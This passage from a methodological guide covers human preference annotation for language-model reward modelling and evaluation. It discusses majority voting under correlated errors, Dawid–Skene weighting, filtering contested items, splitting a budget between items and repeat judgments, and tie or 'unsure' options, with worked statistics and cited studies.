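### Why majorities gain less in practice

The 84 per cent figure assumes that all items are equally hard and that annotators make mistakes independently. The table keeps each annotator's average at 75 per cent but changes how the mistakes are spread across items. In the middle column, annotators are always right on half of the items and right half the time on the others. In the last column, a fifth of the items are misleading, and annotators are right on 15 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest.

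| | All items alike | Half are coin tosses | A fifth are misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator is right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Two annotators agree | 62.5% | 75% | 80.5% |
| Agreed answers that are right | 90% | 83% | 81% |
| Majority of three is right | 84% | 75% | 79% |
| Majority of a huge panel is right | 100% | 75% | 80% |

Agreement is highest in the column with misleading items, but a majority of three gains only four points there, so a high agreement rate does not show that majority votes are working well. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of problem-solvers combine their answers, proves the general rule behind the last row. As a panel grows, the share of items its majority gets wrong approaches the share on which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

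The paper also uses effective sample size to measure what a correlated panel is worth, but with γ, the correlation between voters' correctness, in place of ρ. With the misleading items in the table, γ is 0.48, so three annotators are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 2.1.

A shared shortcut can produce such correlations. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a summariser at OpenAI on 60,000 human labels and found that it mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suggest that some labelers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. However, copying is also an easy way to be accurate, and the instructions did not discourage it. If many labelers used this shortcut, adding more from the same pool would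 not have corrected for it.

It is also realistic to treat some choices as random, since people don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response 68 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent when their original preference had been slight. The sample was small and the task unusual. Still, if each choice matches a person's settled preference 80 per cent of the time, she will agree with herself on 68 per cent of items, and so will two people with identical tastes. Organisers who see two annotators disagree on a third of the items therefore cannot conclude that their tastes differ.

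### Sharing only part of the items

A campaign that only needs to measure agreement between annotators can have several people label the same small part of its items. Ziegler and colleagues collected answers from five labelers on 5 per cent of their queries, which comes to 120 judgments per 100 queries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a later OpenAI paper on models that criticise summaries, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) generally had ten labelers do the same 5 per cent of tasks to check whether they ranked answers alike. If each remaining task goes to one person, that makes 145 judgments per 100 tasks.

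The 2019 design uses 20 extra judgments to collect four more opinions on each of five queries. The same number of judgments could provide a second opinion on each of 20 queries. If all queries are alike, the two plans estimate the agreement rate about equally well. If half the queries are obvious and annotators split evenly on the rest, using 20 queries reduces the variance by more than a third, because a sample of five can easily contain mostly one kind. However, five answers to a query give some idea of how opinion on it is divided. If the population splits 70 to 30 on a query, two annotators will agree 58 per cent of the time, but five will all agree only 17 per cent of the time.

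Comparing labelers with researchers on shared items can expose a misunderstanding early. In the 2019 project, researchers choosing among four summaries agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time but with the labelers only 46 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Stiennon and colleagues responded by working more closely with labelers in the next project. Each labeler got 10 to 20 per cent of her questions from a shared pool, and the team could show labelers the cases on which they disagreed to help them improve.

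They call the resulting statistics "crude measures of quality", and they are right to be cautious about using them to judge individual labelers. A labeler with 200 judgments would have about 30 that a colleague had also labeled. If she agreed with her colleagues on 72 per cent of those, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

### How overlap reveals each annotator's error rate

A majority vote counts everyone equally. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates from the shared items and weights the judgments accordingly. It needs no answer key. For a choice between responses A and B, it usually works like this:

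1. Give each item a provisional answer, such as the majority's.
2. Compare each annotator's judgments with the provisional answers. Estimate how often she chooses A when A is better and how often she chooses B when B is better, and estimate the share of all items on which A is better.
3. Recalculate the probability that A is better on each item. To do this, multiply the overall share for A by the probability that each annotator would have given the answer she gave if A were better, do the same for B, and rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.
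4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item in proportion to these probabilities, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method has found that Ana is right 90 per cent of the time and that Ben and Chloe are each right 60 per cent. Before anyone votes, responses A and B are equally likely to be better. Ana then chooses A, and the other two choose B. Ana's vote multiplies the odds for A by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each of the other votes multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The odds are then 4 to 1 for A, so the method selects A with 80 per cent confidence, despite the majority vote for B. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that majority voting matches the best rule only if all workers are equally accurate.

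It may seem strange that anyone can estimate accuracy without knowing a single right answer. The information comes from comparing pairs of annotators. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their agreement rate is q₁₂, then

$$2q_{12} - 1 = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

Three annotators give three such equations with three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of items, the only solution in which all three annotators do better than chance has them right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) also starts from the pairwise agreement of three workers.

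The agreement rate between two annotators is not enough to work out how accurate each one is, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. An agreement rate of 74 per cent could mean that they are right 90 and 80 per cent of the time, or that one is always right and the other is right 74 per cent of the time. Outside information can resolve the ambiguity. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to labels from two annotators, both language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting error rates.

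The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent. With a fourth annotator, the organiser can test this by estimating each person's accuracy from several different trios and checking whether the estimates agree. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) tried this on automatic classifiers and found that the estimates agreed when error correlations were small and conflicted when they were large. However, the test can miss a bias that everyone shares. If four annotators all judge summaries by whether they look copied, and otherwise make independent errors, the estimates will agree, but they will measure how well each person detects copying.

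An extension called GLAD also allows for differences between items. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains, GLAD gives annotator m an ability α and item i an easiness β, and sets the probability of a correct label to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

When β is near zero, even an able annotator does little better than chance, so the method doesn't treat her disagreement on that item as a sign of poor work.

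Both methods still assume that each item has one right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies a similar assumption in the standard training pipeline, namely that combining conflicting judgments recovers a true signal. In the earlier pool, most people prefer short responses and 15 prefer detailed ones. If every item were a matter of taste, Dawid–Skene would estimate those 15 people's error rate at 80 per cent and count each of their votes for a detailed response as evidence for the short one.

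### What four judgments per item showed

MultiPref makes real disagreement easier to study because every pair of responses has four judgments, two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) reports that the Allen Institute for AI built it with workers from Prolific to learn which items need human judges and which an AI model can label. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the judgments came from a pool of 227 annotators.

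Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences on 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs. That is higher than the rate at which two annotators would disagree, because each additional annotator may dissent. If ties were impossible and each annotator accidentally departed from a common answer on 12 per cent of items, about 40 per cent of items would show a conflict among four annotators, but only 21 per cent between two. HelpSteer2 had three to five annotators per pair, so its rate of 24 per cent is not directly comparable either.

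The researchers also found that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. Such conflicts are harder to explain as occasional slips, although an annotator clicking at random could produce them.

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the samples of contested pairs that the researchers read. Formatting contributed to 20 per cent of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32 per cent in HelpSteer2. In one pair, for example, both answers compared two styles of hot pot, but one used a numbered list and the other used headings. Taste in creative writing contributed to 14 and 22 per cent respectively. In MultiPref, 20 per cent of the disagreements involved two refusals that were worded differently, while HelpSteer2's sample had none of these. A third opinion would produce a label for any of these pairs, but it would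 give no reason to think the label correct.

Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models treat response pairs on which annotators strongly disagree much like clear-cut ones. A model they trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores did the same. It predicted an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

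They then trained reward models on the individual judgments to predict both the average opinion and its spread. One version gives each response a mean score and a variance. On MultiPref, it predicted annotators' choices with 66 per cent accuracy, the same as a standard Bradley–Terry model. It correctly distinguished a strongly contested pair from an uncontested one about 62 per cent of the time, while the standard models did slightly worse than chance. The researchers point out that such a model is cheaper than collecting several judgments on every pair. But 62 per cent is not much better than guessing, and the model still needs training data that several people have judged.

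### Whether to drop contested items

The HelpSteer datasets were filtered to remove disagreement between annotators. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and its vendor kept only the three annotations that agreed most for each sample, removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, and dropped the roughly 10 per cent of samples whose scores were still more than 2 points apart. Overall, they excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues used a similar rule for HelpSteer3, reasoning that a large remaining gap suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

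Wang and colleagues argue that inconsistent scores can make it harder for a reward model to learn what makes a response good. As evidence, they report that a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, a test of reward models, while the same base model trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1 per cent. The original dataset had one annotator per response, but it also had weaker responses and different prompts, so the comparison does not show how much the extra annotators or the filtering helped.

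Rising agreement is not evidence that such a filter works. Weighted kappa for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after clearer guidelines and several rounds of selection, and then to 0.791 after the last removal, but some of that improvement is automatic. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three will always match, so keeping the three closest answers gives perfect agreement on every item. The effect is smaller on a five-point scale, but it still raises agreement.

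Dropping contested items is easier to justify when consensus is itself the aim. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial social chatbot, describes a feature that lets the chatbot add images users didn't ask for. Its developers kept only examples where several reviewers agreed that an image was appropriate and that the description suited the conversation. It seems reasonable for a chatbot not to add an image when people disagree about whether they would welcome the interruption.

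Zhang and colleagues found that an AI grader picked a winner on 74 per cent of MultiPref's contested pairs, about as often as on pairs with clear agreement. They then used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. For 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused, and the benchmark's grader preferred compliance every time. A model therefore loses points if its developer has it refuse whenever any reasonable user would want it to, even though that policy is defensible. The researchers recommend leaving such prompts out of general benchmarks, but developers would then have to test separately how their models handle contested requests.

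In experiments, keeping contested items in the training data has mostly worked better than removing them. In OpenAI's summarisation project, filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labelers' low-confidence judgments were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped. Removing workers with poor agreement did not help.

Gooding and Mansoor tested the question more directly on the same dataset. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a mix of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. The reward model trained on the mixed set was the most accurate on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. The researchers argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously better, and that a reward model learns little from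 such comparisons.

The composition of the training set also affected what the models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
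| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The high-agreement set was better for learning about factual errors and the mixed set for learning about structure and relevance, so the best filter depends on the purpose. The held-out comparisons were a random sample, which may favour models trained on a similar mixture. The results also come from small training sets on one kind of task.

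Organisers can postpone the decision about which judgments to filter out by storing every judgment with its annotator's code and applying any filter to a copy. Developers who want consensus can then exclude the contested items, while those who want to model differences in taste can train on them. If the campaign discards the minority judgments, developers can't check whether those judgments were errors or real differences in taste.

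## More items or more judgments per item

A budget of 6,000 judgments can cover 6,000 items once, 3,000 items twice or 600 items ten times. The best plan depends on whether the organisers want to rank language models, learn how opinion divides on each item, or train a reward model. Ranking is the easiest case to analyse because it uses averages, and the error of an average has a simple formula.

### The error of an average

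Suppose annotators compare responses from a new model and an old one. They score a pair +1 if the new model's response is much better, +0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie, with negative scores if the old model's is better. The average over all judgments measures how strongly people prefer the new model.

A single score can differ from the true average because the new model does unusually well or badly on that item, or because the annotator tends to favour one of the models. The remaining variation, called the residual, includes the annotator's reaction to that particular item and any inconsistency in how she judges. If software assigns the items at random and everyone does the same amount of work, the variance of the average is

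$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{annotator}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{T}$$

where N, J and T are the numbers of items, annotators and judgments, as before. As with the design effect, only more people can shrink the annotator term.

Take an item variance of 0.05, an annotator variance of 0.02 and a residual variance of 0.20. If 100 annotators share 6,000 items and each item gets one judgment, the variance is

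$$\frac{0.05}{6000} + \frac{0.02}{100} + \frac{0.20}{6000} = 0.000242$$

The standard error with single annotation is the square root of this variance, 0.0155. Double annotation halves the number of items, which doubles the item term and raises the standard error to 0.0158. If only 10 people do the work, the standard error with single annotation is 0.045.

| Judgments per item | Items | 10 annotators | 100 annotators | 1,000 annotators |
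|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0.0452 | 0.0155 | 0.0079 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 0.0453 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 10 | 600 | 0.0460 | 0.0178 | 0.0117 |

In this example, the number of annotators matters far more than the number of judgments per item. A million judgments from the same 10 annotators would still leave a standard error of nearly 0.045, while 100 annotators who judged five items each would reduce it to 0.026.

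With the budget and the pool fixed, a second judgment on an item never makes the average more precise, because it takes the place of a new item. Here, a second judgment on every item raises the standard error by only about 2 per cent and lets the organisers measure agreement on every item.

The formula treats new items as free. If a new item costs as much as C judgments, the best number of judgments per item is

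$$k = \sqrt{C \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}}$$

With the variances above, k is 1 when an item costs a quarter as much as a judgment, 2 when it costs the same, and 4 when it costs four times as much. Repeated judgments therefore make sense when specialists write the prompts but are harder to justify when prompts come from a large stock of user requests. They also make sense when the organisers care only about a fixed set of items, because the item term then disappears.

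### Why ranking studies give different advice

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared collecting more items with collecting more ratings per item in machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors that 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems made in translating 181 documents. Three translators rated every document, from a pool of seven for German and six for Chinese. The researchers then drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies. They counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference between systems in one had the same direction in the other.

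For the same number of ratings, studies that rated n documents once were consistently more stable than those that rated n/2 documents twice. Riley and colleagues say the choice depends on whether raters or documents vary more, but the formula explains the result more generally. Both plans used the same pool of raters, so the annotator term was the same, and a second rating per document could only reduce the number of documents.

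For English-to-German translation, stability roughly doubled when one rater judged all the systems' translations of a document, compared with assigning each translation separately. A harsh rater then marks every system down on the same text, so the harshness largely cancels out when the systems are compared. Preference annotation has this advantage built in, because each annotator sees both responses.

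Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Two Emojis of Difference*. They had eight language models summarize the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated all eight models on 290 sentences, giving 6,960 judgments. A conventional test, which treats these three people as the only annotators of interest, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When the researchers treated the three as a sample of possible annotators, none of the differences was significant.

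They measured reliability with a coefficient, G, which is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that comes from real differences between the models:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{sr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ps}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{psr}}{n_p n_r}}$$

Here σ²ₛ is the variance between models, n_r is the number of annotators, and n_p is the number of sentences. The other three terms in the denominator match those in the formula for an average. They account for annotators' differing tastes in models, models' uneven performance across sentences, and the residual.

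The study reached a G of 0.336, well below the usual target of 0.8. The published variances imply that with three annotators, even an unlimited number of sentences would raise G only to about 0.35. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that 27 annotators would reach the target with the same 290 sentences.

Even 27 is probably too low, because the calculation appears to treat the whole observed spread between the models' averages as real. But the researchers' test shows that differences in taste among three annotators would typically produce a spread at least that large even if the models were equally good. With only three annotators, all these estimates are rough.

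One source of the disagreement was a taste for longer answers. Annotators also differed over emojis. One annotator's ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.95 with a ranking by average number of emojis, while another slightly favoured models that used fewer. Annotating more sentences would measure these two tastes more precisely but would not show which is more common. Removing one annotator from the panel changed the winner in two of three cases.

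The two studies' results are compatible if the number of annotators is counted separately from the number of judgments per item. In the translation study, a second rating per item added no annotators, whereas in the emoji study everyone rated every sentence, so each extra judgment per sentence required another annotator. A small pool was also less of a problem in the translation study because its annotators' tastes varied much less. Pairs of translators produced similar overall rankings, with average rank correlations of 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese, while the three pairs of emoji annotators had correlations of −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00.

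The formula predicts that an uneven split of the work should reduce precision. In the translation data, this happened for German, but for Chinese the most uneven studies were the most stable. The raters for Chinese disagreed more on individual documents, so Riley and colleagues suggest that each rater gave a consistent overall ranking only after seeing many of them. They still recommend equal workloads.

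### How many judgments a close comparison needs

A campaign also needs enough judgments in total, and the number depends on how close the models are. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for comparing two models after leaving out ties. If people prefer the better model at a rate of one half plus δ, the number of judgments needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

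Detecting that a win rate of 56 per cent differs from 50 per cent requires about 730 judgments, for a 90 per cent chance of success at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A win rate of 55 per cent requires about 1,050, because the number of judgments needed quadruples each time the margin over 50 per cent halves.

Lee applied the rule to 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 non-tied votes. The median pair was so uneven that 26 votes would have been enough. But six pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50 per cent, and a typical pair in that group needed about 500 votes. On MT-bench, 3 of 15 pairs were this close, and a pair with their median margin would need almost 1,900 judgments. A study that finds no winner after a few hundred judgments may therefore have been too small to detect one.

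Concentrating on the kinds of prompt that separate the models best saves judgments when a few kinds account for most of the difference between the models. Lee proves that if the differences are spread across many kinds, no such plan does substantially better in the worst case than sampling prompts in their natural proportions. Carefully chosen prompts can also make results more consistent, though they cover less of what people ask. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-bench.

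The rule assumes that judgments are independent. Lee checked whether votes on the same prompt were correlated and found almost no effect, but Arena visitors rarely repeat a prompt, so any effect would have been small. Lee did not check whether repeated votes by the same person were correlated.

Accounting for annotator variance considerably increases the number of judgments needed. Suppose the true win rate is 55 per cent and 2 per cent of the variance lies between annotators, the figure assumed earlier for ρ. With 100 annotators, the campaign needs about 1,300 judgments instead of 1,050. With 40, it needs about 2,170, and with 20, no number of judgments is enough. A developer should therefore plan the number of annotators as well as the number of judgments.

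### Learning how opinion divides

An average does not show whether people disagree about individual items. Suppose people choose response A in 70 per cent of judgments. They might split 70 to 30 on every item, or they might all choose A on 70 per cent of the items and B on the rest. One judgment per item cannot distinguish these cases. With two judgments per item, annotators would often disagree in the first case and never in the second.

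With two judgments per item, researchers can estimate how much people disagree overall but learn little about any particular item. If the population splits 70 to 30 on an item, the estimated share has a standard error of 26 percentage points with three judgments, 14 with ten and 6 with fifty. Adding new items does not improve this estimate, although a model trained on them may learn which kinds of item divide people.

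Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many judgments such a model needs. He used 3,113 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. One model learned only each item's majority answer. Others learned the proportions among 3 to 100 randomly chosen judgments on each item. The table shows how much of the improvement from using all 100 each smaller number achieved:

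| Judgments per item | Matching the split of opinion | Identifying disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

The first measure, KL divergence, compares the model's predicted proportions with the human ones. It improves quickly because it depends mostly on the share of people who choose the most popular answer, which a few judgments can estimate roughly. The second measure is whether the model is least certain on the items that divide people most. It depends more on the size of the minority, which a few judgments often miss.

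Training on the proportions of answers from even three judgments per item produced a better model on both measures than training on the majority answer. Kohli also tried making every training label less certain by the same amount, which requires no extra judgments. This improved the match with human proportions but did not help the model identify disputed items.

Every plan used the same number of items, so the plan with 50 judgments per item cost nearly 17 times as much as the plan with three. Kohli acknowledges that the results do not show how to divide a fixed budget. The exact numbers may also differ for preference data, where people choose between two long responses instead of classifying a pair of sentences.

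Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, varied the split of a fixed budget between items and judgments per item. They resampled human ratings to simulate two models, one that reproduced people's answers and one with 30 per cent of its answers randomly altered. They looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could distinguish them.

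On DICES-350, where all 123 annotators had rated all 350 conversations, the best balance between conversations and raters depended on how the researchers scored the models. When they compared the proportion of raters who gave each answer, 1,000 judgments were enough, and the best split was 100 raters on each of 10 conversations. Comparing only the most common answers required 5,000 judgments, with 40 raters on each of 125 conversations.

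For a dataset of toxic comments, unlike DICES, comparing the most common answers worked best with one rating per comment. The two datasets recruit raters differently, which can explain the different results. Each rater of the toxic comments had judged a batch of 20, so 2,500 ratings came from about 125 raters whether the budget covered many comments once or a few comments many times. In DICES, more ratings per conversation meant more raters. The formula for an average does not apply exactly to majority answers, but it is consistent with both results.

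Ignoring that the same people rate many items made the evidence look stronger than it was. For the toxic comments, the budget needed to compare the most common answers rose from 500 to 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch's raters together. Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item. This is good advice for comparing distributions of opinion or when the extra ratings come from new people, but it does not necessarily apply to a campaign meant to estimate an average from a fixed pool of raters.

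### Training a reward model

Few studies have directly tested this trade-off on reward models. The closest evidence from human labels comes from other kinds of task. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, spent a budget of 12,000 labels in different ways, sampling from datasets that already had several labels per item. They trained up to three models on each of four tasks and averaged the scores:

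| Task | 12,000 items labelled once | 4,000 items, majority of three | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive language | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether a sentence follows | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 |

Single labels beat majority labels in all 11 combinations of task and model. The differences were small, and for question answering they were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to explain why they all went in the same direction.

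The last column shows a compromise in which the researchers labelled 10,000 items once, trained a model, and bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 items the model fitted worst. This did slightly better than single labels on average, though the gains were too small to be sure of. Relabelling randomly chosen items did worse than single labels on all four tasks in the one model they tested, so any benefit came from choosing items whose labels were likely to be wrong.

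A rough calculation suggests why single labels are more efficient. In simple models of learning from noisy labels, the value of a label that is right with probability p is proportional to (2p − 1)². A single annotator who is right 75 per cent of the time gives a value of 0.25. A majority vote of three such annotators is right 84 per cent of the time and gives 0.47, but it takes three judgments, so the value per judgment is only 0.16. Single labels give more value per judgment at any accuracy above one half, as long as there are plenty of equally useful new items. Part of the loss from voting occurs because a majority vote discards the difference between unanimous and split results. Training on all three judgments avoids that part of the loss, but the training data still covers only a third as many items.

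There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to preferences. A preference that a model fits badly may come from a minority taste, which relabelling by majority vote would erase. New items also vary in usefulness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million unchecked pairs to its initial data and got almost no improvement, while 290,000 pairs from its checked collection were enough for a small reward model to beat the previous best open one. This is a reason not to buy poor data in bulk, but it doesn't show that the money should go on second judgments, because the two collections differed in more than the number of judgments per pair.

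Experiments on reward models mostly use simulated annotators. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 and, separately, the error rate from 5 to 38 per cent. Its reward models trained as ordinary classifiers improved more consistently with extra labels than its Bradley–Terry models did. Such experiments can help estimate how many extra labels would match a given gain in label accuracy. But the simulated annotators all share the same underlying preferences, so the experiments don't measure the value of recruiting more people.

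The choice of items may matter as much as the number of judgments each one gets. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited budget achieved more when spent on pairs to which the current reward model gave similar scores. The labels were again simulated, and the experiments assumed that every pair cost the same to judge. People are less consistent on close pairs, and in Gooding and Mansoor's experiment the reward model trained on the comparisons with the least agreement performed worst. A campaign with human annotators might therefore gain less from close pairs, or need a second judgment on some of them.

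For a reward model's test set, organisers could also collect more responses to each prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) tried this in simulation with a fixed number of comparisons. The extra responses made the test better at predicting how well the reward model would pick the best of several responses, but the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. They gave no significant advantage in predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

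Existing data would allow a direct test with real preferences. Researchers could train one reward model on a single judgment from every MultiPref pair and another on all four judgments from a quarter of the pairs, so that each uses about 10,000 judgments. Repeating the comparison with judgments from 20 annotators and from 200 would show whether the number of people matters as much for a reward model as it does for an average.

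## Options for not choosing: tie, unsure, flag and skip

An annotator sometimes has no response to pick. The two may be equally good, she may not know enough to tell them apart, or the prompt may make no sense. Under forced choice, she has to pick one anyway. Many interfaces offer at least one alternative, and the five common ones put different information into the dataset:

| Option | What the annotator records | What the organisers can do next |
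|---|---|---|
| Tie | Neither response is better | Use it as a judgment |
| Both bad | Neither response is acceptable | Get better responses |
| Unsure | She cannot tell which is better | Ask someone else |
| Flag | Something is wrong with the item | Repair or remove the item |
| Skip | Nothing | Show the item to the next person |

A flag marks a problem with the item itself, such as a gibberish prompt, and a second careful annotator should usually agree with it. Annotators choose "unsure" when they don't know enough to judge, for example whether a medicine's dose is right, though another annotator may know.

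### Four items that need different answers

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and both responses are the single word "Paris". The correct label is a tie. Forcing the annotator to choose one doesn't harm training here, because a reward model gives identical texts identical scores whichever one the annotator picks. But it lowers measured agreement, since two careful annotators will pick the same response on such items only half the time.

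If a user asks for the capital of Australia, one response might say Sydney and the other Melbourne, which are both wrong. An annotator could call this a tie, but she could say the same of two excellent answers. Choosing "both bad" also tells the organisers that they need better responses. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), an analysis of Arena votes, counts pairs of poor responses as ties, so its tie rate mixes good pairs with bad ones. An ordinary reward model could not use the distinction between "tie" and "both bad", because it learns only from the difference between two scores. An annotator may also prefer one bad response to another. If both give the wrong dose of a medicine, one dose may be harmless and the other fatal. Organisers who want to measure both quality and preference should ask about each separately.

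Suppose two responses recommend different doses of a drug and the annotator doesn't know which is right. If a tie is her only way to avoid choosing, she will record a correct dose and a dangerous one as equally good. If she has to choose, she will probably pick the better-written response. An "unsure" button lets the organisers pass the item to a pharmacist.

Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, uses numbers to distinguish neutral answers from uncertain ones. Annotators use sliders to rate their support for a response and their opposition to it, and the remainder up to 100 per cent counts as hesitation. In Du's examples, a neutral answer has 40 per cent support, 40 per cent opposition and 20 per cent hesitation, while an uncertain one has 30, 20 and 50. Du reports that annotators with sliders agreed more and worked faster than those who made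 a binary choice. This is weak evidence, because only five annotators used each method and Du measured agreement on the sliders with a different formula.

The last item is a prompt that reads "seven the why of blue". An annotator should flag it, but the responses may still differ, since one may ask what the user meant while the other may invent an answer. Real users write such prompts, so organisers who want the model to handle them well need annotators to compare the responses as well as flag the prompt.

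An annotator could skip any of these four items, and the organisers would not know which problem she had met.

### The case for forced choice

Forced choice makes sense when annotators' weak preferences are still right more often than not. By the rough rule used earlier for noisy labels, a judgment from an annotator who picks the better response on 60 per cent of close pairs is worth about a sixth as much as one from an annotator who does so on 75 per cent. But the annotator has already read both responses, so choosing adds almost no work. In OpenAI's summarisation project, labelers' low-confidence judgments improved the reward model.

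Options for not choosing also attract people who want to finish quickly, and agreement scores may not reveal them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) let contractors call two answers equally good, and counted a neutral answer against a non-neutral one as 50 per cent agreement. Someone who called every pair equal without reading it would therefore score at least 50 per cent, compared with 73 per cent agreement among the project's labelers.

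Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, banned ties after a pilot in which ties were concentrated on borderline pairs. Those pairs became the noisiest part of the data, though the researchers give no figures. The team had 16 experts compare long research reports, with at least three experts on each pair. Borderline pairs were probably common, because the team kept only the two best reports for each query.

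Their instructions also told experts to break ties by considering first the report's fit with the user's request, then its usefulness, completeness and coherence. This makes close decisions less arbitrary, but some of the resulting preferences will reflect the researchers' priorities more than the experts'.

Lv and colleagues use majority voting to handle the remaining ambiguity, but three forced votes always produce a majority, even on pairs where the experts are only guessing. The team could identify some of these pairs because experts could report low confidence, which sent the pair back for more judgments. The team discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth vote.

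Experts could also flag a pair as outside their expertise, and the team would then give it to someone else. The campaign thus kept a form of "unsure" even though it banned ties, which is a sensible combination for specialist material.

### People who answer without an opinion

The main argument against forced choice is that people will answer a question even if they have no opinion on it. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many of them had no stable attitude to report.

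Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to preference annotation. They cite the psychologist Jon Krosnick, who argued that people answer anyway because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant. He reported that answers shift dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option. Annotators have a further reason to answer, since they are paid to.

A weak correlation may mean that people have no opinion, but it can also arise because the questions are vague or because people see several sides of an issue and think of different ones each time they answer.

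A "don't know" option can also remove real opinions. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), using nine experiments in household surveys. The option was most popular with people who had less education or put little effort into the survey, and on questions near the end. This suggests some people used it to avoid the work of forming an answer. The remaining answers also weren't more consistent over time, as they should have been if the option had mainly removed answers from people with no real opinion.

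Forced choice can distort the measured preference, while an "unsure" button can reduce the number of judgments. Suppose 100 people judge the same kind of item. Eighty have a preference, and 70 per cent of those prefer response A. The other 20 have none and click at random if they must choose. With forced choice, A gets 66 per cent of the votes. Now suppose there is an "unsure" button, and all 20 press it, along with 30 of the 80, who favour A at the same rate as the rest. A's share returns to 70 per cent, but it rests on half as many judgments.

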